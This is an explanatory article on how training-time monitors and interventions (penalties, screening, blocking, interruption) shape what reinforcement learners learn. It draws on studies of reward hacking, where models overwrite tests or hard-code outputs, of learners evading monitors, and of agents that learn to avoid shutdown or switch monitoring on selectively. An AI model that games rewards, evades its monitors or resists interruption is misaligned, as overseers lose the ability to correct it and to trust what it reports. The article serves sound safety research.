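# The observer effect in training-time oversight: how monitoring changes what an AI system learns

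## What it means for monitoring to change training

Developers who train an AI system often run a second system beside it to catch misbehaviour. If they act on the second system's reports, by taking away reward, discarding attempts or stopping the run, the reports affect what the first system learns. The observer effect in training-time oversight is the resulting difference in the trained system. Developers want to use the same reports both to correct a system and to find out whether it needs correcting, but using them for correction can make them less reliable for finding out.

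*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty on a small scale. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on programming-contest problems. The model had up to three turns to write code, see the test results and revise, and it earned a reward if the visible tests passed. Cheating, for instance by tampering with the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs, could earn the same reward as a real solution. When trained on this reward alone, the model cheated in 82–91% of the solutions that passed. The prompts for this coding environment invited shortcuts by telling the model to get a pass "by any means necessary". The researchers then added a monitor that scored each attempt for cheating, and they subtracted a multiple of the score from the reward. With a large enough multiple, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell to 1–5%.

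By a separate judge model's assessment, this was a success. But Jiang and colleagues also tried a cruder monitor that checked only the words in the code. Late in training, it flagged almost nothing, although cheating was back at 46% of passing attempts, according to a second monitor that was not used in training. An engineer who saw only the reports from the monitor used in training would have seen few flags in both cases. What had the model learned in each?

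### The parts of a training run

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the learner, by scoring its attempts at tasks. The learner's *policy* is the rule that turns situations into actions. For a language model, the policy is a set of probabilities over what to write next, given the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, and the *reward* is the number that a grader gives it. After a batch of rollouts comes an *update*, a small change to the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the same loop of sampling answers, rating them and optimising the model on the ratings for models that learn from human preferences.

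The arithmetic of an update is short enough to write down. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces answer $y$ to task $x$, let $R$ be the reward, and let $b$ be the average reward of several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, the update moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\text{average over rollouts of } \; (R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

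The gradient term is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. The bracket sets the size and sign of the step, so above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely. The expression has no term for what the designer intended.

That omission allows *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a flaw in the task or the grader without doing what the designer intended. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding task with one such flaw. The model gets 3 points if its code passes the tests and half a point if the code compiles, but it can also redefine the function that runs the tests. No prompt hints at this trick, but on their standard problems the model found it in every unmonitored run.

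A *monitor* is a person, program or model outside the learner that inspects its actions, text or internal workings. The simplest automated monitor is a judge, another language model that reads the finished answer. A monitor may also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. On hard enough tasks, a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, so an intention to cheat may show up there. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning or outputs whether it is misbehaving. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats the opportunity that written reasoning offers as fragile, since a change in training rewards could be enough to remove it.

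An *activation probe* is a small classifier trained to recognise some property from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than from the text itself. In the simplest design that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the results into one score. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Their best probes did about as well as prompted language models at spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, those probes were built for a model already in service. Probing a model during training is harder because each update can shift the activations the probe uses.

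Judges and probes usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor flags a rollout. *Recall* is the share of bad rollouts that the monitor flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good rollouts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a lie detector on a language model's activations. Raising its recall from about 35% to 99.8% also raised its false positive rate from zero to 25%.

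Both rates feed straight into what a learner gains by cheating. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that gives the wrong verdict on a random tenth of attempts, so that its recall is 90% and its false positive rate 10%. In their coding task a hack that gets past the monitor earns 3.5 points, and a flag takes 3 of them away. Hacking then pays, on average,

$$0.1 \times 3.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.8 \text{ points.}$$

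An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and earns an average of about 1.25 points after accounting for false alarms, which makes it a better choice than hacking under the monitor. Without the monitor, the hack would earn 3.5 points every time. This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random, but real monitors make systematic errors that a learner can find.

### Defining the effect

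An *intervention* is anything developers or their software do to training because of what a monitor reports. They may impose a *penalty*, which subtracts reward from a flagged rollout, or use *screening*, which drops flagged rollouts from the update. They may also use *blocking*, which prevents or replaces an action before it takes effect.

The observer effect in training is the difference between what the learner becomes with the monitor's interventions and what it would have become without them. For a single behaviour this comes down to a subtraction. Write $B(\theta)$ for how often a model with weights $\theta$ shows the behaviour when nobody is intervening. If $\theta_M$ are the weights at the end of a monitored run and $\theta_0$ the weights at the end of the same run without interventions, the effect on that behaviour is

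$$B(\theta_M) - B(\theta_0).$$

The second term has to be estimated, because no single run can supply both. Researchers estimate it with a *comparison run*, which is identical except that the monitor does not intervene. They need several of these runs because chance plays a large part in whether a model finds a hack. Wong and colleagues ran each of their set-ups ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. On an easier set of problems, only 60% of their unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking, so a single monitored run without hacking would have been little evidence that the monitor had prevented it.

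Comparing the model before and after training takes less compute, but it does not measure the monitor's effect. In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, the model did not overwrite tests before training began. A monitor that worked perfectly would have kept the rate at zero, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown no change, even though the model would have learned to overwrite tests without the monitor.

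The definition also includes changes that nobody intended. When Jiang and colleagues penalised cheating heavily, honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, presumably because solving the problem had become the best remaining way to earn reward. By contrast, Wong and colleagues' model solved slightly fewer problems after training against a simple probe penalty than it had before training started.

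A monitor's report affects training only if it leads to a change in the rollouts or their rewards, because the weight updates depend on these. The second monitor in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues changed neither, so the model would have learned the same things however often the monitor flagged cheating. A logged report can still affect training later if an engineer reads it and repairs the grader or stops the run.

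A monitor's report can affect a model's weights indirectly. In the set-up that Cundy and Gleave studied, a lie detector flags suspicious answers in a dataset so that more careful and more expensive labellers can check them. Their labels then shape the training signal, and the detector influences the policy only through that signal. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human labellers a "deception alarm" has the same effect. A team could easily adopt this arrangement without thinking of it as training against a monitor.

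### Other effects with the same name

"Observer effect" is a borrowed term, not an established technical one for training. Researchers in this area more often write about "training against monitors" or "monitor interventions", and when "observer effect" appears in work on AI, it tends to mean something else.

*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "observer effect" for finished models that behave more safely when they recognise a test. In one comparison, DeepSeek-V3 received harmful requests wrapped in a role-play trick and responded safely 55% of the time under a plain prompt, but 100% of the time when the prompt announced a formal safety evaluation. The weights were the same in both conditions and only the input differed, whereas the observer effect in training is a difference between two sets of weights. By the paper's definition, test awareness also requires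 the model to recognise its situation. A model in training need not represent the monitor, or the grader, for a penalty to change it, because the update changes its weights directly. Both effects can occur in one system when a model reasons about its overseers during training, and that makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

The closest human analogue is the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour that comes from knowing that one is being studied. The name comes from a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago, where output rose between 1924 and 1933 among workers whom managers were supervising closely for a research programme. The evidence for the effect is weaker than its fame suggests. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* covers 19 studies designed to test for it; most found some sign of it, but they differed too much to support confident conclusions about its size, its mechanism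 or the conditions that produce it. Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, uses "observer effect" and "Hawthorne effect" interchangeably and applies them to people who suspect that an AI system is recording them. In his own research, some participants posted less on social media, and with less emotion, once they knew their accounts were being monitored. Awareness was enough to change those participants' behaviour, but monitoring has no such effect on a learner in training unless something about it reaches the learner's inputs or updates.

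In physics, the observer effect comes from the measurement itself. A tyre gauge, for example, lets out a little air and so lowers the pressure it measures. A software monitor can copy a model's text or activations without changing them, so monitoring disturbs training only through what people do with the readings. Unlike physicists, developers can therefore choose to observe without disturbing the model, but doing so means giving up the chance to correct it.

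### What a fall in misbehaviour can mean

If visible misbehaviour drops once a monitor starts to intervene, the learner may have unlearned the behaviour or never picked it up. In either case, it will continue to behave well after the monitor is removed. Cundy and Gleave got honest models from training with a lie detector when the detector's recall was high enough or when a strong enough penalty kept the learner close to the model it started from.

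Or the monitor alone may be preventing the behaviour. If software blocks every dangerous action before it does harm, the learner may never be penalised for choosing such actions and may keep choosing them. This is *reliance*, behaviour that is acceptable only while the monitor corrects it, and it becomes apparent when somebody switches the monitor off.

The remaining possibility is *evasion*, in which the misbehaviour continues in a form the monitor misses, as it did with the word-based monitor of Jiang and colleagues. Switching that monitor off would reveal nothing new, because it had already stopped catching anything. To find the behaviour, developers need another check, such as a *held-out monitor* whose reports have never been used in training.

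## The routes by which an intervention reaches the learner

Whether a learner gives up a behaviour, relies on its monitor or evades it depends partly on how developers use the monitor's reports in training. Developers can penalise or screen a finished rollout, block an action or stop a rollout partway through, withhold reward when no monitor is active, or change the settings that govern the whole run. Each of these changes a different quantity in the update. Because an update compares rollouts, intervening on one also changes what the learner learns from the others.

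### The group-normalised update

Wong and colleagues trained their model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the developers of DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics, introduced in 2024. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task and earns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Attempt $i$ then gets an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

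which takes the place of $R - b$ in the simple update. According to *Tricks or Traps?* (2025), emphasising the differences between answers to the same prompt in this way keeps the learning signal reliable even when rewards are rare. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, though, the standard deviation is zero. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and in such a group every advantage is then zero as well. The learner gets no push from that task in either direction.

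As Lambert explains, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. It does not estimate which part of the answer earned the reward. If a program solves half the problem and then overwrites the tests on its last line, the update reinforces the legitimate code and the last line equally.

The table shows how interventions change these numbers for an invented group of four attempts, using the rewards from Wong and colleagues' coding task. One attempt overwrites the tests and another solves the problem, so each earns 3.5 points. The other two compile but fail, so each earns 0.5. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, which gives the advantages in the top row. The other rows show the same attempts after different interventions.

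| | Hack | Correct solution | Failure | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Penalty of 3 on the hack | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Hack screened out | no update | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Penalty of 3 on the correct solution, by mistake | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the number of attempts. Dividing by one less would shrink every advantage somewhat without changing its sign.

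### Penalties

Penalizing one response changes its reward, which also changes the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the penalty lowers the hack's reward to that of an honest failure. The update then reinforces the correct solution more strongly and discourages the two failures less, although the monitor flagged none of these three responses.

A larger penalty on the hack also changes how the other attempts affect the learner. If the penalty is 6 instead of 3, the advantages become −1.41 for the hack, +1.41 for the solution and zero for both failures. The hack is now scored as the worst attempt, but the learner gets a weaker push towards the solution and none away from ordinary failure.

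Sometimes the size of the penalty has no effect. Suppose all four attempts fail and the monitor flags one of them. The flagged failure gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58, whether the penalty is a third of a point or thirty points, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. Even a light penalty can therefore dominate the update on tasks that the learner cannot yet solve.

The bottom row of the table combines a false alarm with a miss. The monitor penalises the honest solution and misses the hack, which raises the hack's advantage from the +1 it would have had without a monitor to +1.73. Misses also matter more as a hack spreads. If all four attempts hack and the monitor catches them all, they earn equal rewards and the penalty has no effect on what the model learns. If it catches only three, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, and the update favours whatever set that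 attempt apart from the others.

Wong and colleagues found that this reweighting could ruin a run. Typically, the monitor penalised most attempts at a problem, including some that were not hacks. A few junk answers, such as a program that only printed "Hello, world!", escaped the penalty and so outscored the flagged attempts that had also failed. The updates made junk more likely until the model produced almost nothing else. Only 12 of the project's 670 runs collapsed, two of them from a different cause.

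The form of the penalty affects how many rollouts lose reward. A *thresholded* penalty subtracts a fixed amount from rollouts that score above the monitor's threshold. A *progressive* penalty is proportional to the monitor's score, so nearly every rollout loses something, and honest attempts that look less suspicious are favored over other honest attempts. At the heaviest progressive setting that Wong and colleagues tried, the average penalty was close to the whole reward for a correct answer. They suspect this is why collapses were more common at that setting.

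Because a penalty applies to every token in a response, a mistaken one also penalizes good code. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier version of their project, the same researchers simulated less accurate monitors and found that the model learned less about programming. They think that at 70% accuracy the model was probably associating the penalty with legitimate parts of its solutions.

Lambert describes a 2025 proposal to stop dividing by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to tasks on which the attempts differ little. Without it, the size of a penalty would always affect the update. A penalty on one attempt would still reweight the others, however, because it would lower the mean they are compared with.

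### Screening

In Wong and colleagues' version of screening, the software computes the mean and standard deviation from the unflagged rollouts alone and sets the flagged rollout's reward-driven contribution to zero. The flagged rollout still counts towards the separate KL term, which keeps the model close to the one it started from.

Unlike a penalty, screening does not mark the hack as bad in the update. Suppose the correct solution in the example also overwrote the tests, though it didn't need to. A monitor that screens out only attempts that cheat *instead of* solving the problem would leave this solution in the group. It would get +1.41, and the update would reinforce the overwriting along with the solution. A penalty on the hack would at least have discouraged the code that the two attempts share. Wong and colleagues think this explains why reward hacking emerged in four of ten runs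 even when they screened with perfect labels. Attempts to overwrite the tests kept increasing among the rollouts that stayed in.

Screening also shrinks the batch. If the monitor removes three of four attempts, the remaining one has nothing to be compared with, so its advantage is zero. If it removes most of a batch, the few remaining rollouts, including any hacks the monitor missed, determine the whole update. *Steering RL Training* describes one run in which the monitor eventually screened out more than half of all rollouts. The missed hacks then had more influence on each update, and the model ended up hacking.

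### Blocking an action and stopping early

Penalties and screening leave the rollout unchanged, but a monitor that blocks an action changes the rollout while it is happening, which also changes the later situations and rewards the learner can learn from.

*A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues) presents WiseML, a monitor of this kind for agents that learn to move around small grid worlds. WiseML sits between the agent and the environment and checks each proposed action against hand-written rules. A rule may require, for instance, that some condition never holds or that one event always comes before another. In *enforcing* mode, WiseML replaces a forbidden action with a safe one and also changes the reward. In *shaping* mode, it lets the action through and changes only the reward.

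When a monitor replaces an action, the training software can record either the action the learner proposed or the replacement. If it records the proposal, the learner gets the reward that the safe replacement earned, and a good reward makes the dangerous proposal more likely. If it records the replacement, the update pushes the learner towards a safe action it did not choose, and the learner gets no direct experience of where its own choice would have led. WiseML blocks the action to protect the environment and subtracts reward for the attempted violation to teach the learner not to propose it. In 150 randomly generated grid worlds, it blocked every violation, and the agents learned up to 55% faster than without it. Mallozzi and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the changes in reward.

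A monitor can also end the rollout, which removes all the reward the learner would have collected afterwards. Whether this discourages the behaviour depends on what that reward would have been. In the coding example, stopping the hack before the tests run might leave it with a reward of zero, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3.5. Its advantage would then be −0.81, compared with −0.45 for each failure, because it would lose even the half point for compiling.

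In other tasks, ending the attempt early acts as a reward. For example, a robot might lose 0.2 points for every second it takes and have 20 seconds of work left. If a monitor ends the attempt whenever the robot does something dangerous but adds no penalty, the dangerous act avoids a 4-point loss. Unless finishing the job earns more than that, the update will favour the dangerous act.

### Reward that arrives only under monitoring

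In many settings, a learner gets feedback only when somebody is watching. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The owner doesn't complain, but the spill is as unwelcome as if they had been in the room.

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task, consists of states, actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and rewards. Parisi and colleagues add a monitor with its own states, actions and rewards. The environment produces a reward after every action, but the agent receives it only when the monitor is in the right state, and otherwise gets a blank, written $\bot$. The agent should maximise the sum of the *true* rewards, including those it never receives, and the monitor's rewards, which can be negative.

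This intervention determines whether the update has a reward to use, and its effect on learning then depends on how the training software treats a missing reward. Parisi and colleagues illustrate the problem with three positions in a row, A, B and C. Moving from B to A loses 10 points, and moving back earns 2. Between B and C, one direction loses a point and the other earns it back, so going back and forth between them breaks even and is the best available policy. If the agent can choose at each step whether to be monitored, and the software counts a missing reward as zero, the agent can move to A unmonitored and turn on monitoring for the way back. The software then records a gain of 2 points per round trip, although the agent actually loses 8.

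They then tested several ways of handling the blank in a three-by-three grid with a goal worth 1 point and, in the harder versions, cells with a 10-point penalty. In two of the versions, the agent could ask for monitoring, with a penalty of 0.2 points per step. When blanks counted as zero, the agent learned to walk through the penalty cells unmonitored and to ask for monitoring as it reached the goal. When the software skipped the update after a blank, the agent learned to ask for monitoring all the time, despite the penalty. In a third version, a button in the grid switched monitoring on and off. The agent that skipped updates found its way to the goal with the monitor on but moved at random with it off, because no update had ever changed its behaviour in that condition. Like screening, skipping updates has the weakness that the learner keeps whatever tendencies it already had wherever the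 updates are missing.

The button version also produced the early-ending problem. The agent received a penalty of 0.2 for each step that monitoring was on, and one algorithm estimated future task reward and future monitoring penalties separately. In the starting corner, the best move by the monitoring estimate was a short cut across the penalty cells, which would have ended the episode sooner, while the best move by the task estimate was along the safe path. The agent acted on the sum of the two estimates, which was highest for moving into the wall.

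The treatment that worked in every version was to learn a model of the rewards from the monitored steps and use its predictions to fill in the blanks. Parisi and colleagues prove that this approach reaches an optimal policy if the agent can get from any situation to any other, if it can observe the reward for every action at least some of the time, and if the monitor is truthful, meaning that it passes on either the true reward or a blank. The last condition is hard to meet. When a monitor for reward hacking misses a cheat, it passes on an undeserved full reward instead of a blank, and a reward model trained on such cases would learn to predict that reward.

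### Changing the training settings

A monitor can change the settings of a training run without acting on any particular rollout. In *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026), the language model GPT-5.4 manages these settings. At intervals it reads a summary of the run, including recent test results and the outcomes of its earlier decisions, and either leaves the settings alone or proposes a change. A smaller model turns the proposal into a structured command, and a fixed program rejects any command that goes outside the permitted range or changes a setting too much in one step.

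The Manager cannot edit the learner's weights, but its settings affect almost every other part of the update. The learning rate scales every step. Reward coefficients change $R$ for all later rollouts. An entropy bonus adds a term that rewards randomness in the policy, which keeps the learner trying different actions. The Manager can also undo updates by restoring an earlier saved copy of the learner, although it did this only once.

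Rao and Advani tested the Manager on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They started some runs with reckless settings, including a learning rate ten times the healthy one and a collision penalty of 1 instead of 5. Without the Manager, these runs ended with 12% safe success. With the Manager, which cut the learning rate and the entropy bonus and raised the collision penalty to 10, they reached 76%, compared with 70% for runs that had healthy settings throughout. Under the same instructions, the Manager improved overcautious runs from 41% to 71%. The experiments were small, with three runs per condition, and the researchers had created the failures on purpose. They did not compare the Manager with a hand-built controller for the same faults.

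Changes of this kind are imprecise. A lower learning rate slows the learning of good habits as well as bad ones, and a higher collision penalty changes the value of every path near an obstacle. They are also easy to overdo because their effects take time to appear. In one run where the Manager had no access to its earlier decisions, it intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 when it had that history. It kept cutting entropy and raising the collision penalty before earlier changes could take effect, and the run ended at 66% safe success. Engineers who repair the grader after reading a monitor's log use the same route, with the same delay between the report and its effect.

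### What the learner meets next

The arithmetic so far covers a single update. But the updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts, so an intervention also affects which attempts are available to reward, flag or screen later.

Much can depend on a few rollouts at the start of a run. In *Steering RL Training*, the untrained model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of attempts, which is about one every four updates at 256 attempts per update. But a rare success on a hard problem gets a very large advantage. If one attempt in a group of 16 earns 3.5 points by hacking and the other 15 fail with 0.5, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87. A few such updates make hacking more common, which gives later updates more hacks to reinforce. Without intervention, the model was hacking regularly after 80 to 100 updates.

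An early intervention can break this chain while it still consists of a handful of rollouts. The chain can also start when a monitor misses a hack early on. In one run from the same project, the researchers penalised hacks with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. It missed a few hacks around the fiftieth update, and the run ended with a high rate of hacking.

Honest successes weaken the chain as well. If eight of the other 15 attempts in the group solve the problem, the lone hack's advantage falls from +3.87 to +0.88. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that hacking emerged about 70 updates later on average when they trained on easier problems. A monitor that wrongly penalises honest solutions removes some of this protection.

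Interventions also keep the learner from having some experiences. If a monitor blocks every step towards a hazard, the rollouts include neither the hazard nor recovery from it. If it screens out nearly every attempt at some kind of task, the learner's behaviour on that task changes only as a by-product of training on others. A strong penalty can also make a behaviour so rare that the monitor almost never detects it and later updates stop acting on it directly.

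After the first intervention that changes an update, the monitored run and its comparison run begin to draw different rollouts, and the gap can widen with every batch. Subtracting the logged penalties therefore cannot recover the monitor's effect.

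## When a learner ignores interventions and when it adapts to them

Two learners trained under the same blocking monitor can end up with different policies. One keeps proposing the forbidden action as if it had never been blocked, while the other learns a route that avoids the monitor. For some simple algorithms, researchers have proved which of these will happen. The outcome depends on what the algorithm assumes about the learner's next actions when it estimates future reward.

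### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The designers still want the boxes from outside, but the shutdowns lower the average reward for going out, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. A robot that could reach its own off button might learn to disable it for the same reason.

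Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy instead of an event in its surroundings. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learner chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, then under interruptions it acts according to

$$\text{INT}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s).$$

Let $I(s)$ be the chance that situation $s$ triggers an interruption, $\theta_t$ the chance that a triggered interruption takes effect at step $t$, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy that takes over, such as standing still. A learner is *safely interruptible* if its own policy $\pi$ still approaches the one that would earn the most reward if the learner were never interrupted again. This must hold for any trigger and any takeover policy, with $\theta_t$ rising towards 1. The definition rules out learning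 to seek or avoid interruptions.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can meet this definition, but its close relative Sarsa does not. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. After a step that earns $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, each algorithm moves one entry in the table towards a target:

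$$\text{Q-learning: } \; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } \; r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning's target uses the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the learner takes it. Sarsa's target uses $a_{\text{next}}$, the action the learner takes next, which an interruption may have imposed.

A two-room example from Orseau and Armstrong's proof shows how Sarsa adapts to interruptions while Q-learning ignores them. A learner can stay in the first room for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a second room for a reward of 1. Its next step there also gives a reward of 1, unless an interruption forces an action that gives 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa's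 estimates include the forced action, so it learns to stay. Q-learning still learns to move, because an interruption changes which table entry it updates next but not the value that entry approaches.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing only how it computes the target. The modified version draws the next action from the learner's own policy, even if an interruption made the learner take a different action.

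The guarantee requires the learner to try every action in every situation infinitely often, which it cannot do if a button always stops it in the same place, so $\theta_t$ has to rise slowly. The schedule $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$ works, where $c$ is a positive constant no greater than 1. With $c = 1$, pressing the button would still have no effect about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but gives the learner fewer chances to explore the places where people press it.

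Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown would reduce its reward. Nobody could run this agent on a real computer, so the proof shows only that an agent can be very good at learning and still be indifferent to interruption.

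### Learning from somebody else's interruptions

The guarantee for a single learner can fail when several learners share an environment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car loses a little reward for following too closely but gains more from the extra speed, so it learns to tailgate. Nobody interrupted Bob's car, but it learned from the interruptions to Adam's. As a result, Adam cannot brake safely even when there is snow on the road.

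With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so there may be no single optimum for them to approach. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to each update. Given the current tables, the situation and the action, the probabilities of the next table values must not depend on $\theta_t$. This definition, called *dynamic safe interruptibility*, also requires the learners to keep exploring.

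Q-learning meets the requirement if each learner's table has an entry for every combination of the learners' actions, but not if each learner records only its own actions. Suppose two learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point when their choices match, and interruptions force the first to play 0 and the second to play 1. The more often the interruptions take effect, the less often the first learner earns a point by playing 0. If its table doesn't record its partner's actions, the algorithm lowers the value it assigns to 0.

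Tables of joint actions quickly become too large to use. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead propose signaling every interruption to all the learners and deleting every step on which one occurred. This resembles screening, and it can introduce its own bias. For example, deleting every move that leads to a location would make that location look unreachable. Their proof avoids this problem because, in their model, the chance of an interruption depends on the situation and the actions but not on the outcome. Screening a language model's rollouts does not meet that condition when the monitor reads the finished attempt before deciding whether to discard it.

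### Chosen and executed actions

An interruption is one of many reasons why a learner may end up doing something other than what its policy chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover all such cases with a *modified-action Markov decision process*,

$$\widetilde{\mathcal{M}} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_S, P_A, R, \gamma).$$

Five of the six parts make up an ordinary Markov decision process, in which $P_S$ gives the probabilities of moving between situations. The new part, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, is the probability that the learner executes action $a$ in situation $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary task, this equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the learner in a simulation before letting it act, or who reads a network's activations. It covers a robot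 with a damaged motor too.

A learner can adapt to modifications in two ways. It may steer towards situations where the modifications restrict it less, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch, which Langlois and Everitt call an *adversarial state incentive*. Or it may change its action in the current situation to avoid triggering the modification, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. Here an incentive is a property of the objective an algorithm optimises, not a desire of the learner.

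Langlois and Everitt then ask which policies satisfy four common objectives when $P_A$ modifies the actions. In an ordinary task, all four have the same optimal policies.

*Reward maximisation* is the objective of methods such as evolution strategies, which try whole policies and keep changes that increase total reward. By Proposition 1, a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal with the modifications in place, so both incentives are present.

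*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning. Its solution satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

and the policy takes the action with the highest value. $P_A$ does not appear anywhere in this equation. Proposition 2 follows at once: the solution is the optimal policy for the same task *without* modifications, and neither incentive is present. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result to overrides that depend on the whole policy.

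The *virtual policy value* replaces the maximum with the value of an action drawn from the learner's own policy, $a' \sim \pi(s')$, as the repaired Sarsa does. $P_A$ is again absent, so Proposition 3 has the same conclusion as Proposition 2.

The *empirical policy value* uses the action that the learner actually executes next, $a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')$, as in ordinary Sarsa. Proposition 4 shows that, for any fixed policy, this gives the correct values for the behaviour that occurs. But the learner then chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$, which is the value of $a$ *if the learner gets to execute it*. It therefore has the state incentive, because it accounts for overrides in later situations, but not the policy incentive, because it ignores any override of its current action.

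Sometimes no policy satisfies the empirical objective. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which a supervisor overrides an action only when the policy chooses it with certainty. The action looks best as long as the policy sometimes chooses another. Once the policy always chooses it, the override makes it look worse than another option, so no choice is stable.

### A supervised corridor

An invented example shows how the objectives differ. A learner starts at a fork. The long road gives a reward of 6. The short road gives no reward itself but leads to a corridor with three possible actions. "Proceed" gives 10, but half the time a supervisor replaces it with "stop", which gives 0. A slower step gives 9, and the supervisor never replaces it. There is no discounting, and the software records the action the learner executes.

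By Bellman optimality, the corridor is worth the maximum of 10, 9 and 0. The learner takes the short road and proceeds. The virtual policy value gives the same answer. Under the empirical policy value, "proceed" still has the highest entry in the corridor, because it pays 10 whenever the learner executes it. The learner would choose it there, so the corridor is worth

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5,$$

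which is less than the 6 for the long road. Reward maximisation compares whole policies by what they earn and finds that the short road with the slower step earns 9.

| Objective | Value given to the short road | Road taken | Choice in the corridor | Average reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | 10 | short | proceed | 5 |
| Virtual policy value | 10 | short | proceed | 5 |
| Empirical policy value | 5 | long | never gets there | 6 |
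| Reward maximisation | 9 | short | slower step | 9 |

The learner that ignores the supervisor earns the least. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that in this kind of decision problem, ignoring how the overrides work will usually be suboptimal.

The slower step may be the safe way through the corridor, in which case reward maximisation has taught the learner what the supervisor wanted. But if it is the same dangerous act in a form that the supervisor fails to recognise, the learner has found a way to evade the supervisor. The update is the same in both cases, so whether the supervisor should welcome the slower step depends on something outside the model.

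The supervisor's choice of replacement action also matters. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that designers usually substitute either a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller. If the supervisor in the example replaced "proceed" with the slower step instead of "stop", proceeding would earn 9.5 on average. All four objectives would then lead the learner to choose the short road and "proceed", because the interventions would reduce its reward too little to be worth avoiding. Armstrong had earlier proposed a related remedy, in which the learner receives extra reward to make up for what it loses when interrupted. Either approach removes the incentive to avoid the supervisor, but the learner keeps proposing the action that the supervisor is meant to prevent.

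A change in record-keeping can also reverse the result. If the software credited each reward to the action that the learner *proposed*, Q-learning in the corridor would learn that "proceed" yields 5 on average, and it would choose the slower step, just like reward maximisation. Q-learning would adapt to the supervisor in this case because the supervisor would be part of its environment.

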